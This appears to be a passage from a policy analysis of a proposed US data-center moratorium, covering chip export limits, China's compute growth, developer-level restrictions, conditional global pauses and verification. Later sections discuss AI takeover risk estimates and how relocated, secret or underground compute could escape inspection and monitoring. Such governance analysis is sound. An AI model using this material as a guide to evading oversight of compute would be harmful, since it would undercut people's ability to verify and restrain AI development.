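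Enforcement would be easiest at the factories. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which examines how governments could enforce an international AI agreement, considers it feasible to track every new chip or even halt production, because only a few companies make advanced chips, package them or supply their memory. But most of those companies are in Taiwan, South Korea and other countries that the clause would cut off. Their governments would have to help enforce a law that would deprive them of AI computing and much of their export income.

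**China** is the clause's biggest gap. It would lose the Nvidia chips it can now buy legally, and smugglers would have fewer new chips to sell it, but the clause wouldn't affect chips that China designs and makes itself. If American computing stopped growing and China's doubled every year from about a tenth of the world total, China would catch up in just under three years. At 50% growth a year, it would need about five. China may struggle to reach either rate without foreign chips, since its factories can't yet make enough advanced ones.

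The clause would probably stop most of the leakage to the Gulf, Malaysia and other hosts by denying chips to almost every American ally. That may make the clause harder to pass and keep in force than the moratorium.

### Does restriction only help China?

Critics of American restrictions argue that rivals would build whatever the United States gave up. Trump put this bluntly when he warned that China would take all the data centers. Amodei (2026) wants AI to advance more slowly, but argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing it is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build it first.

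The worked example supports part of this argument. China's share of new computing rises in every version, and it rises most when the cut is largest. But if the United States acts alone, China adds only the 6 GW it would have added anyway. Its share rises because the United States builds less, not because American projects move there.

The AI Futures Project makes the best case for the United States slowing down even if China does not. It puts the American lead at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped completely. Chinese developers gain a lot by training on the outputs of American models and using methods discovered in the United States, so an American halt would slow them too. If China then came close to taking the lead, the United States could speed up again.

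The group thinks the year could be very valuable. In an example, it puts the risk of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% if development proceeds at full speed, and at around 40% if the United States regulates well while staying ahead. The group says it is highly uncertain about these rough figures, but they show why some people would accept a smaller American lead in exchange for time.

A data center moratorium, unlike a halt in AI development, would let American companies go on training models with most of the world's AI computing, so China would probably take longer than a year to catch up. But Chinese developers would also keep learning from the new American models. The United States would gain less time for safety research than from a halt, and would find its lead harder to recover because new data centers take a year or more to build.

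### Restricting developers instead of buildings

Some of the people who most want to slow AI don't think data centers are the best target. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who campaigns for an international pause, argues that a moratorium on data centers "isn't enough" (Krueger, 2026, *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*). Krueger and 26 other researchers want factories to switch from making chips that can train AI to making "inference-only" chips, which could only run approved models.

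Relocation would matter much less with such chips. A new data center in Johor could serve customers but could not produce a more capable model, no matter who owned it. Governments would also have to find and control the older chips. Krueger reports that they could locate more than 99.9% of them. That looks optimistic, since Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China through 2025 is equal to about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the time. Missing even 0.1% of the world total would have left about 20,000 H100-equivalents unlocated.

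The AI Futures Project instead proposes limiting how American developers use their computing power. In one version, each developer would have to use at least 70% of it to serve outside customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for making its models more capable. In a complete pause, developers would use all of it to serve outside customers. Auditors working inside the companies would check that they complied.

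These limits would be much harder to escape by moving, because a rule for OpenAI would cover its work in Abu Dhabi, while a rule for buildings in the United States would not. A rule for companies could also take effect immediately at existing data centers, without waiting for a shortage of computing power. The remaining risk is that work would shift to foreign developers, who could hire American researchers or rent the computing power that American companies no longer needed.

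A moratorium on data center construction is easier to check than a limit on AI research. Anyone can use satellite images to see whether a company is building, while an auditor needs access and expertise to tell safety research from work that makes a model more capable. A moratorium also has many supporters who care about electricity bills and noise, though they might lose interest once a project moved elsewhere.

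Observers disagree about how many voters want to slow AI itself. Krueger argues that the midterm votes were about AI and not only about data centers, and cites polls in which most Americans support a pause. Amodei has called opposition to data centers "largely a symbol or outlet for broader economic anxieties about AI", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). If either is right, moving a data center from Ohio to Finland would not satisfy many of the people who voted against it.

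### Pausing only if others do

Several leaders of AI companies have said they would slow down if their competitors did. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were also pausing. The following month, Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms. Sanders's office quoted both statements in support of the moratorium bill, but the bill doesn't meet their condition, because it would bind companies in the United States first and rely on export controls to bring in other countries later.

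Amodei has kept to that condition. In December 2026 he backed a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that includes China, and warned against delays by the United States alone (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*). His plan would start with independent evaluators inside AI companies. The companies and governments of democratic countries would then agree on a slower pace, and the United States would seek an understanding with China while keeping its export controls. According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, an Anthropic report also found that a pause by one developer would achieve much less than a verified pause by leading developers in several countries.

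In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of the leading AI developers made a similar request. They signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI. They wanted governments to be able to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time, according to Fortune (2026).

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project agrees that a long slowdown needs China's participation, but he would reverse the order. He wants the United States to pause AI research first, to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing the lead. Lifland thinks that making AI very safe will take many years, far more time than the American lead could provide.

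The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether acting first makes a joint agreement more or less likely. A domestic moratorium could show that the United States is willing to make real sacrifices. It could also weaken the American negotiating position if China decided it only had to wait. Neither side has much evidence, because no country has tried it. China dismissed the American companies' own proposal as a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

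### Who can inspect computing that has moved?

Relocation can make AI harder to oversee even if the world's total computing stays the same. Congress can require data centers in the United States to admit inspectors. The moratorium bill would let the Energy Department inspect these data centers and demand information. The bill would also require quarterly reports on matters such as electricity, water and wages, but the reports wouldn't have to include the number of chips or what models a company was training.

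American regulators have no right to enter a building in another country, as an article in the national security publication Lawfare points out. They can require an American operator to report what it does there, and auditors can examine a developer's records at its headquarters, wherever its chips are. Neither method reveals much about a data center that a foreign company owns and uses itself. The US could make inspection rights a condition of export licences, but approved companies in the UAE no longer need licences, so this option is mostly gone there.

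An emergency shutdown would also become less certain. If OpenAI obeyed an American order to stop work in Abu Dhabi, G42 might restart the chips for another customer, whereas in Texas officials could keep the power off.

Relocation would cause the most trouble for an international agreement to slow AI. To enforce limits on AI training, governments would have to locate nearly all large groups of chips and check how they were being used. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that such checks work only on chips that inspectors already monitor, so they cannot detect training in a secret data center. Banned research is even harder to detect, because a developer can do it by running an existing model on relatively few chips.

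*The Closing Window* (2026), which studies how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, finds that monitoring chip production is much easier than locating chips already sold and spread around the world. Each year that developers send more chips to countries without a tracking system, they add to the number that inspectors would later have to find. Governments that expect to one day want an agreement to slow AI would therefore benefit from recording now where chips go, whether or not they restrict data center construction.

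Relocation also increases the number of countries that an agreement to slow AI would need to include. Today an agreement between the United States and China would cover more than four-fifths of the world's AI computing. In the worked example where the United States acts alone, other countries build 19 of the 25 GW that the world adds over three years. An agreement that left those countries out would miss three-quarters of that new computing, and they would have little reason to give up an industry they had just gained.

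Some proposals would deliberately let other countries keep building data centers. The blog Continuations suggests a simple agreement between the United States and China that would allow other countries more gigawatt-scale data centers to serve their own populations. The agreement would need rules about who could use those sites, since American or Chinese developers could otherwise rent them to train models that their own governments had forbidden.

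How easily inspectors can find a data center also depends on the type of site. A 1 GW campus in the desert is visible from space and needs power lines that are hard to hide. The UAE's reported plan to spread its data centers across the country and put some underground would protect them from Iranian missiles, but would also make them harder to count by satellite.
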